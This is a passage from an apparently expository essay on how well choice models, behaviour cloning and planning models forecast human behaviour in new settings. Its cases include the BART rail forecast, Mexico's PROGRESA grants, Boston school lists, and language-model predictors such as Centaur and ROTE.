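Google's trips came from people who had navigation switched on, so the recorded routes partly reflect the app's recommendations rather than the drivers' own choices. Suppose 60% of the drivers near the stadium follow an app that always picks the fastest route, and the rest choose as before. Only 32% of all drivers then take the main road. A modeller who fits one reward to everybody would estimate a weight on turns of about −0.06 and conclude that turns hardly matter to drivers.

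In the new district, this wrong reward predicts that 13% will take the main road. This is close to the true figure of 12% because the app works the same way there. When the company then keeps its users out of residential streets, the share rises to 72%, but the fitted model still predicts 13%.

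## How well do they predict choices among options that did not exist?

A route through an unfamiliar district still has a travel time, turns and road types, and a fitted reward already has a weight for each. But a new option may have features that no earlier option had. The best-known attempt to forecast demand for such an option was for Bay Area Rapid Transit, an electric railway that opened around San Francisco in the early 1970s. Before the trains ran, the economist Daniel McFadden and his team at Berkeley studied how commuters chose between cars and buses, and used those choices to predict how many people would take the train.

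Planners at the time mostly used gravity models, McFadden recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002). These models divide a city into zones and assume that traffic between two zones is proportional to their sizes and falls as the travel time between them rises. McFadden thought they were too coarse to predict the effects of a new railway, and proposed modelling individual travellers instead. His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed people again in 1975, when the BART railway was running. By his account, the team forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, and it carried 6.2%. The official forecast had been about 15%.

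Economists still cite these three numbers. Hardy, Doh and colleagues repeat them in *The Accuracy of Transit System Ridership Forecasts and Capital Cost Estimates* and suggest that the forecast's quality may help explain McFadden's Nobel Prize. But the 6.3% leaves out everyone who might have walked to a BART station, and the model failed badly for those people.

### Building a railway out of buses

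The evidence comes from Kenneth Train's *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977), which describes a model fitted to the commuting choices of 771 workers before BART opened. Of these, 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to a bus. The model is a multinomial logit, the economists' name for softmax choice from a list of options. Each commuter makes a single decision, with no later steps to plan.

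The value of each option is a weighted sum of its features and the commuter's circumstances. A minute on a bus subtracts 0.0259 and a minute on foot subtracts 0.0689, so commuters disliked a minute of walking about 2.7 times as much as a minute of riding. The model also has a weight on cost relative to wages, which implies that a commuter would give up about 2.4 hours' pay after tax to avoid an hour on foot.

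To add BART to the model, Train calculated how long each commuter would spend walking, waiting and riding, and applied the same weights as for the bus. Suppose a woman's daily bus journey takes 60 minutes of riding and 10 of walking, which gives it a value of −2.24. The BART journey would take 40 minutes of riding and 20 of walking, which gives it a value of −2.41. If fares and waiting times are equal, she is 0.84 times as likely to take BART as the bus. If she took the bus on 20% of days before BART opened, the model predicts that she will take the bus on 17%, BART on 14% and her other options on 68%.

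Besides minutes and fares, the model includes a constant for each kind of trip, which stands for the average effect of whatever the modeller has not measured. The modeller has to choose the constants for BART before anyone has ridden it. Train assumed that walking or taking a bus to BART was like walking to a bus, and that driving to BART was like driving to a bus, although only 30 people in the sample had driven to a bus.

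These borrowed numbers strongly affect the predictions. For a household with two drivers and two cars, the terms for driving to a bus add up to −1.18, compared with zero for walking to one. Before accounting for time, the model therefore makes a commuter from this household about three times as likely to walk to the station as to drive there.

### Where the 6.3% comes from

Train applied the weights to a new sample of commuters, drawn after BART opened. The shares he reports are consistent with a sample of 635 people, 43 of whom took BART. He then removed walking to BART from everyone's options, dropped the four people who had walked there, and repeated the forecast.

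| Way to work | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, no walking to BART | Actual, no walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus, on foot or by car | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART, on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% | – | – |
| BART, by bus | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| BART, by car | 3.9% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
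| BART in total | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The last two columns match the shares that McFadden published in every row, so his famous comparison is Train's second one. With all the options included, the same model predicted a 12.3% share for BART, but the true share was 6.8%. It predicted that about 48 people in the sample would walk to BART, and four did.

A forecaster in 1972 could have produced the 6.3% only by already knowing that hardly anybody would walk to the station. The official forecast of 15% did not rule out walking to the station, so the fair comparison is with the 12.3%. The choice model was still better on that comparison, although the official figure covered all work trips in the area and Train's covered a small sample.

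Removing the walkers also improved the rest of the forecast. The prediction for driving to BART rose from 3.9% to 5.3%, a much larger proportional change than for driving all the way to work. Presumably many of the people the model had wrongly predicted would walk to the station might well have driven there. With walking ruled out, the model predicted that more of them would drive to the station, as the actual passengers did.

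The remaining match is partly luck. Only 39 of the 631 people left in the sample took BART. If those 631 were a random sample, the true share could easily have been anywhere from about 4.3% to 8.1%, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points is weak evidence of how accurate the model was.

### Red buses and blue buses

In the example of the woman with two possible journeys, BART took 3 percentage points from the bus and 12 from everything else. Most people would expect a new train to draw more heavily on the bus. The softmax rule does not allow for this, because the ratio of any two probabilities is

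P(i)/P(j) = exp(Vᵢ − Vⱼ),

where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the values of options i and j. No third option appears in the formula. Economists call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives. It is very convenient for forecasting, because a modeller can add a new option by calculating its value and then scaling down the old probabilities in proportion. It also let Train delete walking to BART and still have a consistent forecast for the other options.

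Softmax can mispredict choices when one option is listed as two. In the standard counterexample, which Bierlaire presents in *Nested logit models*, a commuter chooses between a car and an equally fast bus with probability 1/2 each. If some of the buses are red and the others blue, and the modeller lists the colours as separate options, softmax gives the car, the red bus and the blue bus a probability of 1/3 each. A commuter who doesn't care about colour would still drive half the time.

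A nested logit deals with this by grouping similar options. The commuter first chooses between the car and buses in general, then between the colours. For two equally good buses that are each as good as the car,

P(car) = 1/(1 + 2^λ),

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the unmeasured attractions of the two buses are separate. At λ = 1 they are entirely separate, and the car gets 1/3 as before. As λ approaches 0 the buses become the same option, and the car gets 1/2. At λ = 0.5 it gets 0.41. The modeller must therefore know how much a new option has in common with the old ones, which is hard to estimate before anyone has chosen it.

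BART added three options to Train's list at once, all of them public transport, so one would expect softmax to predict too many passengers. Its forecast for buses and trains together was 37% too high. Train tried two models in which a traveller first chooses between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then between kinds of public transport. In one, the value of public transport was based on its most likely option, and the forecast was 35% too high. The other combined the values of all the public transport options, as a nested logit does, and its forecast was 22% too high.

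He concluded that independence from irrelevant alternatives might have contributed to the error but was not a primary cause. The second model removed about two fifths of the excess, but most of the error remained.

### Why so few people walked to the station

Train then asked whether BART had features that the bus weights could not capture. Commuters might mind riding less on a comfortable train, waiting less in an indoor station, and walking more when the station is in the middle of a car park. He refitted the model to people's choices after the opening and found no significant difference between the bus and BART in how much people minded riding, waiting or walking. Only four people in the sample had walked to a station, so the result is weak evidence about walking.

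He found that walking to BART needed its own constant, significantly below the zero carried over from the bus. Something the model left out was keeping people away. If all commuters had been alike, the constant needed to turn the predicted share into the actual one would have been about −2.5, which is what the model would subtract for 37 extra minutes of walking a day. But a constant fitted after the event only measures the shortfall, so it doesn't show what to expect of a railway in another city.

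The other fault was in the travel times for the period after the opening, which the project took from a computer simulation of the transport system that planners expected to exist by 1980. Its staff removed the unbuilt bus lines from the simulation but forgot to lengthen the walks to the remaining stops. In the data, the average walk to the bus took 1.78 times as long before BART as after it, although the bus network had hardly changed.

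With an error of that size, such as recording 9 minutes of walking a day for a commuter who really walks 16, the model overstates her odds of taking the bus by about 60%. This would help explain why Train's second forecast still had too many people on buses. It explains much less about BART, since planners knew fairly accurately where the stations would be. Train called his diagnosis tentative and was preparing to repeat the test with times calculated by hand.

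McFadden accepts that his team was "right for the wrong reasons" to some extent, and says that it overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport. As a partial remedy, he says, researchers can now ask people to choose between carefully described hypothetical options, which shows how they perceive something new before it exists. Such a survey in 1972 could have identified commuters who would never walk through a station car park.

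### School grants in Mexico

People's response to a new price is easier to predict than their response to a new railway, because they already respond to other prices. In 1997 Mexico began a programme called PROGRESA, which paid poor families if their children attended at least 85% of school days. The grants were largest for grades 7 to 9, when more children leave school to work, and slightly higher for girls. Together with smaller payments for food and health, the grants averaged about $55 a month, roughly a quarter of a family's income.

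The government tested the programme in 506 villages, assigning 320 at random to receive it and 186 to serve as a comparison. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model of Child Schooling and Fertility*, used this trial to test a forecast. They fitted a model of families' decisions using only data from families without grants, in the comparison villages and in the programme villages before payments began. They then simulated the grants and compared the predicted effect with the trial's result.

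No family in the data had faced a grant or any other change in the direct cost of school, but the wages that children gave up by going to school did vary. Suppose the parents earn 200 a month, their son could earn 60, and the grant for attending school is 25. The family has 225 if he goes to school and 260 if he works. A family without a grant faces the same two amounts if the parents earn 225 and the son could earn 35. If families care only about the total money and about schooling itself, the modeller can learn how the first family will respond to the grant by observing what the second family chooses.

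That condition can fail if parents treat a government grant as money for the child but the child's wages as money for the household. Villages where children earn more may also have worse schools, and the modeller would then attribute to wages some absences that the schools caused.

In the full model, each couple is a planner in the sense of the earlier sections. Every year the couple decides whether to have another child and how their children up to age 15 should spend their time, considering how each decision will affect later years. Couples differ in lasting ways that the modeller can't see, and their incomes and preferences also vary at random.

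Todd and Wolpin report that the predicted effects tracked the experimental ones closely, and they reached the same conclusion in the published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006). They point out that a close fit to the original data would have been weaker evidence, because modellers usually try several versions of a model and keep one that fits.

The trial also removed two sources of error that most forecasters face, so it tested the choice model almost in isolation. Random assignment meant that the families who received grants were, on average, just like those in the comparison villages, so forecasters did not have to predict who would be choosing. They also knew what the families would be offered, because the schedule of grants was public.

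One threat to the test was that families in the comparison villages might have kept their children in school because they expected to join the programme later. Officials took care not to tell them that they would. Todd and Wolpin reasoned that this expectation could have affected choices in 1998 but not in 1997, before the programme started, and their model fitted both years about equally well.

They also simulated grants the government had not tried, such as a bonus for finishing junior secondary school, or money with no attendance requirement. They found a schedule that would raise schooling by more at a similar cost. The trial supports these forecasts only indirectly, because it tested just one schedule. A family's response to a monthly payment may not predict its response to a bonus several years away, particularly if the family is as impatient as the procrastinator with the paper to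 write.

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, instead used the experimental data from the same trial to fit their model. Todd and Wolpin note that an earlier version of that work could let a peso from the grant count differently from a peso earned by the child, which they could not do. But a model fitted to the trial's outcome can no longer forecast that outcome.

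Todd and Wolpin also describe an older test. In 1982 a firm that had given workers good reasons to stay until 55 offered those over 55 a bonus to retire. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise fitted a planning model to earlier retirements, and it predicted the response to the bonus better than a simpler statistical model did. As in Mexico, the new element was money, which the old data already covered.

### New school lists in Boston

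Forecasters rarely know in advance who will be choosing. The economist Parag Pathak and his colleague Peng Shi faced this problem when Boston was changing the list of public schools to which each family could apply. Families had previously chosen within three large zones. The new plan gave each family its own list, based on which schools were near its home and how well they performed. Thousands of families would be choosing from lists that nobody had faced before, although the schools were not new.

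Pathak and Shi fitted choice models to the rankings that families submitted under the old zones, and the city used their forecasts when it picked the plan. They then published updated forecasts before families applied under the new lists. The forecasts covered how far children would travel, families' access to good schools, and how many children would be left without a place. Because the forecasts were already public, Pathak and Shi could not adjust the model or drop an awkward option after seeing what happened.

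The results were mixed. In one of the two entry grades Pathak and Shi examined, a simple ad hoc rule for how families rank schools predicted as well as the choice models did. They traced most of the models' failure to do better to errors in predicting the applicants' characteristics. When they gave the models the real applicants' characteristics, the models predicted better than the simple rule, both on which schools families ranked and on the outcomes the city cared about.

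A good choice model can look no better than a bad one, as an example with invented numbers shows. A school has 60 places. The good model correctly predicts that half of the families will want a place, and the bad one predicts 30%. The forecaster expects 100 families to apply, so the good model predicts 50 takers and the bad one 30, and neither predicts that anyone will be turned away.

In fact 160 families apply, 80 want the school and 20 are turned away. Both forecasts predicted that none would be. Given the correct number of families, the good model would have predicted 20, but the bad one would still have predicted none, since 30% of 160 is 48 and the school has 60 places.

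This analysis came after the outcome, so it does not improve the original forecast. A city choosing a plan needs to predict who will apply as well as what they will choose. But the analysis does show that a better estimate of who would apply would have helped, while a more elaborate model of how families choose would not have helped much. In the BART test, by contrast, the largest error came from the choice model's treatment of one unfamiliar option. Train used commuters sampled after the opening, so he did not need to predict who they would be.

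### Forecasting the rest of the city

Official forecasts for new railways depend on even more inputs than the Boston ones. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* describes the usual procedure. Forecasters first predict how many trips people will make between each pair of neighbourhoods, then how many of those will be by train, by car or on foot, and then which routes people will take. They also need assumptions about how the region's population and economy will change. The result of each stage goes into the next, so errors can multiply. If each of three successive stages inflates the result by 20%, the final forecast is 73% too high.

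The record is poor. According to Transfers Magazine, a 1989 study by Don Pickrell of the ten federally funded rail projects then running in the United States found that forecasts exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average, and that every one was too high. For 15 projects completed between 2008 and 2011, the average excess was 48%, and four carried more passengers than forecast. Hardy and colleagues collected data on 47 American projects, including bus lines with their own lanes, and also found smaller errors in the later ones. But forecasts for new lines can still be wrong in either direction, and the one for the Orange Line in Los Angeles was too low by more than 200%.

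Errors that mostly run in one direction are unlikely to come from softmax noise or bad luck. The people who commission a forecast often want the railway built. One forecaster told Transfers Magazine that rushed staff tend to look for mistakes when predicted ridership is low. A surprisingly high figure is welcome, and any mistake behind it can stay in the model for the next project.

Forecasters got better at finding such mistakes after 2003, when the federal transit agency introduced a program called Summit. It was designed to calculate how much travel time a project would save, but it also printed detailed reports on the ridership forecasts. Staff could see for the first time where the predicted passengers were coming from, and many of the old models turned out to have serious errors. The evidence that Summit improved accuracy comes partly from interviews with 13 people in the business,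 and the projects of 2008 to 2011 also differed from Pickrell's in other ways. Still, such a report would have shown the BART team that its forecast had more than half of passengers arriving on foot.

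## Does simulating a planner predict better than learning the behaviour directly?

The BART forecast went wrong because Train had to assume that commuters would treat a walk to the train like a walk to the bus. Behaviour cloning avoids this assumption by copying recorded choices, but in 1972 there were no records of anyone riding BART for it to copy.

A planning model can work with little data. If Alice's reward has only three or four weights, a few dozen varied lunch trips may be enough to estimate them, and the rest comes from the map, whether old or new. But more data won't correct a wrong assumption about how she chooses. A flexible learner can pick up her detour past the doughnut shop, or a preference for streets that point towards the goal, without anyone specifying these habits in advance.

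That flexibility takes a lot of data, especially to model one person. In chess, a family of neural networks called Maia predicts the moves of human players at a given level. *Matilda* (2026) describes an attempt to adapt Maia to individual players. The adapted models predicted those players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points better but needed at least 5,000 games from each player. With about 1,000 games, the general model was often better. A later method starts from similar players and needs only about 20 games, so much of the information needed to model one person can come from others.

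### How small errors add up

A clone that is nearly perfect at each corner can still predict a whole walk badly. Suppose it copies the walker's turn correctly 99% of the time on her usual route, which has 20 corners. A wrong turn puts it on a street that isn't in her log, and suppose it never finds its way back. It then completes the route only 82% of the time, and on average walks about 2 of the 20 blocks in the wrong place. On a route twice as long, it walks about 7 of the 40 blocks in the wrong place. As long as errors are rare, the number of wrong blocks grows roughly with the square of the route's length.

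If the clone could correct each mistake immediately, those averages would be only 0.2 and 0.4 blocks. A planner can nearly do this because it can compute a route to the café from any corner, including one it reached by mistake. A clone can learn to recover too, but only if the log includes mornings when the walker missed her turn and found her way back.

Covariate shift is the machine-learning term for the mismatch between the states in the data and the states the clone reaches. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes it in chess networks trained to copy a program that searches many moves ahead. The training games contain the positions the searching program reached. The network plays without search and is weaker, so it reaches different positions, which it is less prepared for.

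Many published accuracy figures don't reflect this problem, because the usual test returns the model to the agent's real path after each predicted step. The walker's clone scores 99% on that test. In a forecast for a new district, the real path is unknown, so the model has to continue from its own predictions, including any mistakes.

### Lotteries in 44 groups

Economists have compared the two approaches on choices between risky and certain payments, which don't require planning several steps ahead. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues collected data on 44 groups of participants from 14 earlier papers. Each participant had stated the certain payment they considered as good as a given lottery with two possible prizes. The researchers fitted each model to one group's answers and used it to predict another group's.

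Two of the models came from economic theory. Expected utility has one parameter, for how much a person dislikes risk. Cumulative prospect theory has four, and allows for people treating gains and losses differently and giving small probabilities too much weight. The two flexible learners were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which predicts from the answers to similar lotteries.

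When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested the models on the same group, using separate answers for the test, both flexible learners beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The advantage was small, since prospect theory's error was on average only 6% larger than the random forest's. To measure performance on a new group, they used

normalised transfer error = (error on the new group of a model fitted to another group) / (smallest error of any model fitted to the new group itself).

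A value of 1 means that nothing was lost by using the other group's data. The middle 90% of values ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest was sometimes far worse than prospect theory and rarely much better.

When Andrews and colleagues looked only at 30 groups from different countries, nearly all of whom had seen the same 27 lotteries, the forest and the economic models had indistinguishable ranges of raw error. This suggests that the forest's difficulty was mainly with new lotteries rather than with quirks it had learned from the people it was fitted to, since it predicted about as well as the economic models for new people.

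In their example, someone says that a 50% chance of $10 is worth $3 to her. A decision tree fitted to that one answer predicts $3 for every lottery, even one that pays $20 one time in ten and $10 otherwise, where she can't win less than $10. An expected utility model fitted to the same answer predicts just under $11 for that lottery.

The gap between the random forest and prospect theory was widest for models fitted to three groups who had seen only one pair of prizes, with varying probabilities. For those models, the random forest's error was typically about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times for the rest. Fitting the models to three groups instead of one narrowed the gap. A learner trained on sufficiently varied data needs theory less, because fewer of the new questions fall outside that data.

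### Routines written as programs

A night guard can walk clockwise round any building by following one rule, without planning. A list of his turns in one building would be no use in the next. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ROTE, a method for inferring such rules. A language model reads a record of what an agent saw and did, then writes short Python programs that could have produced that behaviour. ROTE then weighs the programs using Bayes' rule, much as a modeller weighs candidate rewards.

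Each program picks one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With six actions and an ε of 0.1, a program gets 0.9 for each action it predicts correctly and 0.02 for each one it gets wrong. A program that predicts 18 of 20 actions is therefore 45 times as probable as one that predicts 17, if the two started out equally probable. The forecast is a weighted vote among the most probable programs.

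Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in two simulated worlds. The first, Construction, is a small grid with walls and coloured blocks, for which they wrote ten agents by hand. Some agents patrolled the walls or swept the grid row by row, and others searched for the shortest path to a block. Ten people also acted out these routines. The second, Partnr, is a simulated home where agents run by language models do chores. The task there was to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next.

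They compared ROTE with behaviour cloning, a language model asked directly for the next action, and AutoToM, which uses a language model to suggest what the agent might believe and want, then applies inverse planning. For each method that used a language model, the table gives the best accuracy across the versions and language models they tried.

| What the method predicted | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM |
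|---|---|---|---|
| Ten actions of a hand-written agent | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| Ten actions of a person acting out a routine | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| The next tool used in the simulated home | 54% | 33% | 5% |

Behaviour cloning was also less accurate than ROTE in all three tests. The paper's headline gain of up to 50% appears to be relative. For the hand-written agents, 52% is 18 percentage points higher than 34%, a relative increase of about half.

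Those figures are for agents in the same environments where ROTE had observed them. In a separate test, ROTE observed a hand-written agent for 20 steps, then predicted its next ten actions in a different grid, using the same programs with the same weights. It was less accurate than in the original grid but still significantly more accurate than every other method tested. Jha and colleagues plot these accuracies but don't list the values, and they didn't run this test with people.

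The comparison favours ROTE because the agents in Construction were small programs, which is what ROTE searches for, and the people were instructed to behave like them. Random guessing among the six actions would be right 17% of the time, so on the human data AutoToM and the plain language model were no better than chance, or barely better.

AutoToM also scored exactly zero in every test with two of the three language models, which suggests that it gave no usable answers. These results show that inverse planning built on small language models can fail, but not how a planner with the right map and a sensible list of goals would have performed.

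A comparison with human forecasters is more useful for judging when planning matters. Another 25 people predicted what the actors would do next, and ROTE was about as accurate as they were overall. It was more accurate than they were on repetitive routines, such as moving up and down, but less accurate when the actor was pursuing a goal, such as taking all the pink blocks to a corner. In the simulated home, Jha and colleagues found that forcing the programs to follow a fixed set of stages made their predictions worse. They suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better.

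### Language models trained on people's choices

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) applied behaviour cloning much more broadly, training a large language model on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, each written out as text. In the paper, published in *Nature* in 2025, they claim that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

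*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports results for the two-step task, which psychologists use to distinguish planning from habit. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.51, compared with 0.588 for a learning model designed for the task and tested on participants left out of its fit. These scores mean that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 60% to the choice a person made, while the specialised model assigned 56%. Random guessing would assign 50%.

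Predicting new participants is easier than predicting a new experiment. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments with a different cover story, a different structure or a new subject area, and reported that it generalised. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes Centaur's performance on entirely new kinds of experiment as still under debate, with some evidence of success.

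*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports one such success. It used data simulated by Centaur to look for theories of how people choose between options with several features, and some of those theories also held for real people. The task used numerical features, and Centaur had been trained on a version with yes-or-no features, so the task was new but not very different. The paper suggests that the independence of each choice from earlier ones also helped.

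Sequences of choices are harder. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicts people's choices well, but that the behaviour it generates by itself differs systematically from theirs. One test used a task where the better option changes and participants have to adapt, a type of task Centaur had trained on. Centaur is given the person's real earlier choices when it predicts, but only its own when it simulates, so its errors may add up as those of the walker's clone did. However, Centaur's simulated two-step data did reproduce the human mix of planners and non-planners.

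Small changes in the wording of a question can also make these predictions less accurate. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared people's judgements of moral scenarios with those of language models, and found that when the scenarios were reworded, the models' answers did not consistently change as people's did. Centaur matched people better than two older GPT models did, but not well enough to support the claim that it can predict behaviour in any experiment.

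Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that it only continues a story about an experiment, rather than taking part in one. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), it models behaviour without modelling cognition, and could model almost any data with regular patterns in the same way. Neither objection makes its forecasts less accurate. But Centaur has nothing comparable to a planner's reward, which a modeller can examine to judge whether it should still apply in a new setting.

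### Games that nobody had played

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, use theory to write instructions for a language model. In their first game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who doesn't think about the opponent asks for 20, someone who expects the opponent to ask for 20 asks for 19, and someone who expects 19 asks for 18. Manning and Horton told GPT-4o to reason through different numbers of these steps, then chose the mixture of instructions that best matched fewer than 200 human answers.

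For comparison, they fitted mixtures of instructions that had nothing to do with strategy. One set told the model to act as a historical figure, and the best mixture, which was 89% Julius Caesar, predicted poorly even in the original game. Another set told the model always to pick a certain number. With the right proportions, this mixture matched the human answers in the original game perfectly, but it did worse than a model with no special instructions on two variants of the game. The strategic mixture did better than the uninstructed model on both variants. In four new games with lower numbers, its error was 53% to 73% smaller than the uninstructed model's.

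A language model might do well on a familiar game because its training data included the results. To make this unlikely, Manning and Horton defined 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the bonus and the rule for winning it, and drew 1,500 at random. They had fixed the strategic mixture months before these games existed. In total, 4,249 people played 1,490 of the games. The next table shows how much more probability the mixture gave to their choices than other forecasts did.

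| Compared with | Average probability ratio | Share of games where the mixture did better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 | 72% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, a standard model of limited strategic reasoning | 1.48 | 64% |
| Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is best given the other's | 1.38 | 62% |
| Equal probability for every choice | 1.22 | not compared here |

In the last row, the mixture beat equal probabilities by less than it beat either theory, so giving every choice the same probability would also have beaten both theories, by about 21% and 13%. The measure severely penalises confident mistakes, and the two theories often put most of their probability on one or two numbers. The cognitive hierarchy model also used a standard setting from earlier research, because there were no data from these games to fit it.

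The theory and GPT-4o each predicted badly alone. Together they did better, probably because GPT-4o could work out what "think one step ahead" means under rules that no economist had analysed. The size of the gain is specific to GPT-4o, and newer models might need the theory less.

### Planning close to human habit

A planner can also use a learned policy directly. Two years before the work on planning budgets, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined search with a network that imitates people. Let τ(a) be the probability that the imitating network gives to action a, and Q(a) the value that search finds for it. The combined policy π maximises

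Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The first sum is the expected value of the action. The second, called the KL divergence, is zero when π equals τ and grows as they move apart, and λ sets how much that distance matters. The solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

If the network gives every action the same probability, this is softmax choice with β = 1/λ. Otherwise, search adjusts each action's human probability. Suppose a chess player has three possible moves, and the value of each move is the player's chance of winning after making it.

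| Move | Human habit | Value | Combined, λ = 1 | Combined, λ = 0.1 | Combined, λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural move | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Less common move | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Strange but strong move | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

At λ = 1 the forecast is almost pure imitation, and at λ = 0.02 it is close to a chess engine's choice. The best value for prediction lies between these, and the modeller has to find it from data. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the chess and Go program AlphaZero, makes roughly the same trade-off when a learned policy guides it, though it measures the distance from τ in the other direction.

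For chess, Jacob and colleagues added such a search to Maia. For Go, they trained a network on professional games. The table shows how often each method's first choice matched the human player's move.

| Players | Imitation alone | With search, best setting | With search, weakest pull towards imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
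| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains from search are small, and for the weakest players they are barely larger than the margin of error. They grow with the players' skill, which makes sense if stronger players look further ahead. Search helped even more when a network trained on weaker players was used to predict stronger ones. This setting is mildly new, and planning made up for some of what the training data lacked. Search that was too weakly constrained to follow human habits made the predictions worse than no search.

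The combination also played much better than imitation alone. In some settings it won more than 90% of games against the raw network while predicting people more accurately. Playing strength matters for forecasting because a simulation that plays far below the level of the people it represents will soon reach positions those people would have avoided.

The result was less favourable in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time. When the combined method was weighted fairly strongly towards human habit, it predicted people's moves only as well as imitation did, although it scored 1.4 times as high in the game. Programs that had learned mainly by playing against themselves predicted 29% and 38% of people's orders. An agent that is very good at a game may therefore predict poorly how people play it.

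Imitation has also improved since then. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces Maia-3, trained on online games from January 2023 to July 2025, which *Matilda* calls the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. Its main test uses games from 2022 and leaves out the first ten moves of each, because a network can easily memorise openings. *Matilda* adds a search guided by Maia-3, so the two approaches are still developing together.

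### Which approach suits which forecast

In the walker's old neighbourhood, a model trained to copy three months of her walks will probably predict her route better than a simulated planner, since it can learn that she takes the long way round on Fridays without representing the reason. The same is true of well-travelled roads, where Google's route model improved by memorising a separate number for each segment.

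In the new district, whether simulating a planner predicts better depends on whether other people's walks have been recorded there. If there are records from thousands of residents, a flexible model trained on them has to predict new people on familiar streets. The random forest did about as well as prospect theory with that kind of change. Her own log can then adjust the forecast towards her tastes, as the 20 games did for individual chess players. The forecast would still need correcting for what a newcomer doesn't know.

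If the district has just been built, there is no local behaviour to learn from, so the modeller needs a planner, or at least a rule that applies on any street. A rule is enough when the person is following a habit, such as eating at the first place she passes. A planner is better when she has a goal that the streets make harder to reach, for example if she has 40 minutes for lunch and the café is across a river. Even then, the planner needs the right goal, as in the CoinRun example.

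The combined method suits forecasts where the steps are familiar but their consequences are not. Pedestrians' habits at crossings and corners probably carry over to the new district, and a network could learn them from walks elsewhere, but finding out that a pleasant street ends at the river requires searching the new map.

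## How can one tell beforehand whether a forecast will hold?

A modeller who has chosen a planner, a clone or a mixture of both still doesn't know how far to trust its forecast for the new district. A model can score well on the usual check, which is to predict a hidden random sample of the recorded choices, and still fail in that district.

### Leaving out a whole office

Suppose the walker, a café-lover, has spent equal time at three offices. She chose the café on 62% of days at the first office, where it was three blocks further than the doughnut shop, on 88% at the second, where the two were equally far, and on 27% at the third, where the café was six blocks further. One modeller fits a planner with a weight on the café and a weight on walking. Another records only her share of café lunches at each office.

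If a random tenth of the lunches is hidden, the planner and the record of shares get the same score, because each hidden lunch has plenty of others from the same office to represent it. If the third office is hidden entirely, the other two still provide enough data to estimate both of the planner's weights, and it forecasts 27%. The record has no entry for the third office, so its best available forecast is the average of the other two, 75%. The planner then gives her actual lunches a typical probability of 56%, while the record gives them 34%, less than the 50% from a coin toss.

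*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) distinguishes out-of-sample tests, which use held-out data from the same setting, from out-of-domain tests, which use data from a different setting, such as another group of people. Improving a model's out-of-sample score can worsen its out-of-domain score. When Andrews and colleagues tuned flexible machine-learning models on held-out answers from the same group of people, the models predicted other groups less well than they did with default settings.

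The same work shows how to turn such tests into a limit on the error in a new place. The modeller fits the model in one old environment, records its error in each of the others, and repeats this for every pair. If the new environment comes from the same source as the old ones, its error will stay below the τ-th quantile of the recorded errors with a probability of at least

τ(n − r)/(n + 1),

where n is the number of old environments and r the number used for each fit. With 44 groups, r = 1 and τ = 0.95, this is 91%. With five neighbourhoods, the guarantee is only 67% even for the largest of the 20 recorded errors. Logging more lunches in those five neighbourhoods may improve the model, but only more neighbourhoods can strengthen the guarantee.

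The modeller must also decide what counts as an environment. Hiding one street at a time tests forecasts for other streets in the same districts, not for another district. Andrews and colleagues add that the periods before and after a new policy are unlikely to come from the same source. Their method can still handle this if the modeller has before-and-after pairs from earlier changes. For a new railway, that would mean a series of tests like Train's, each on a different line.

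### Forecasting from every explanation that fits

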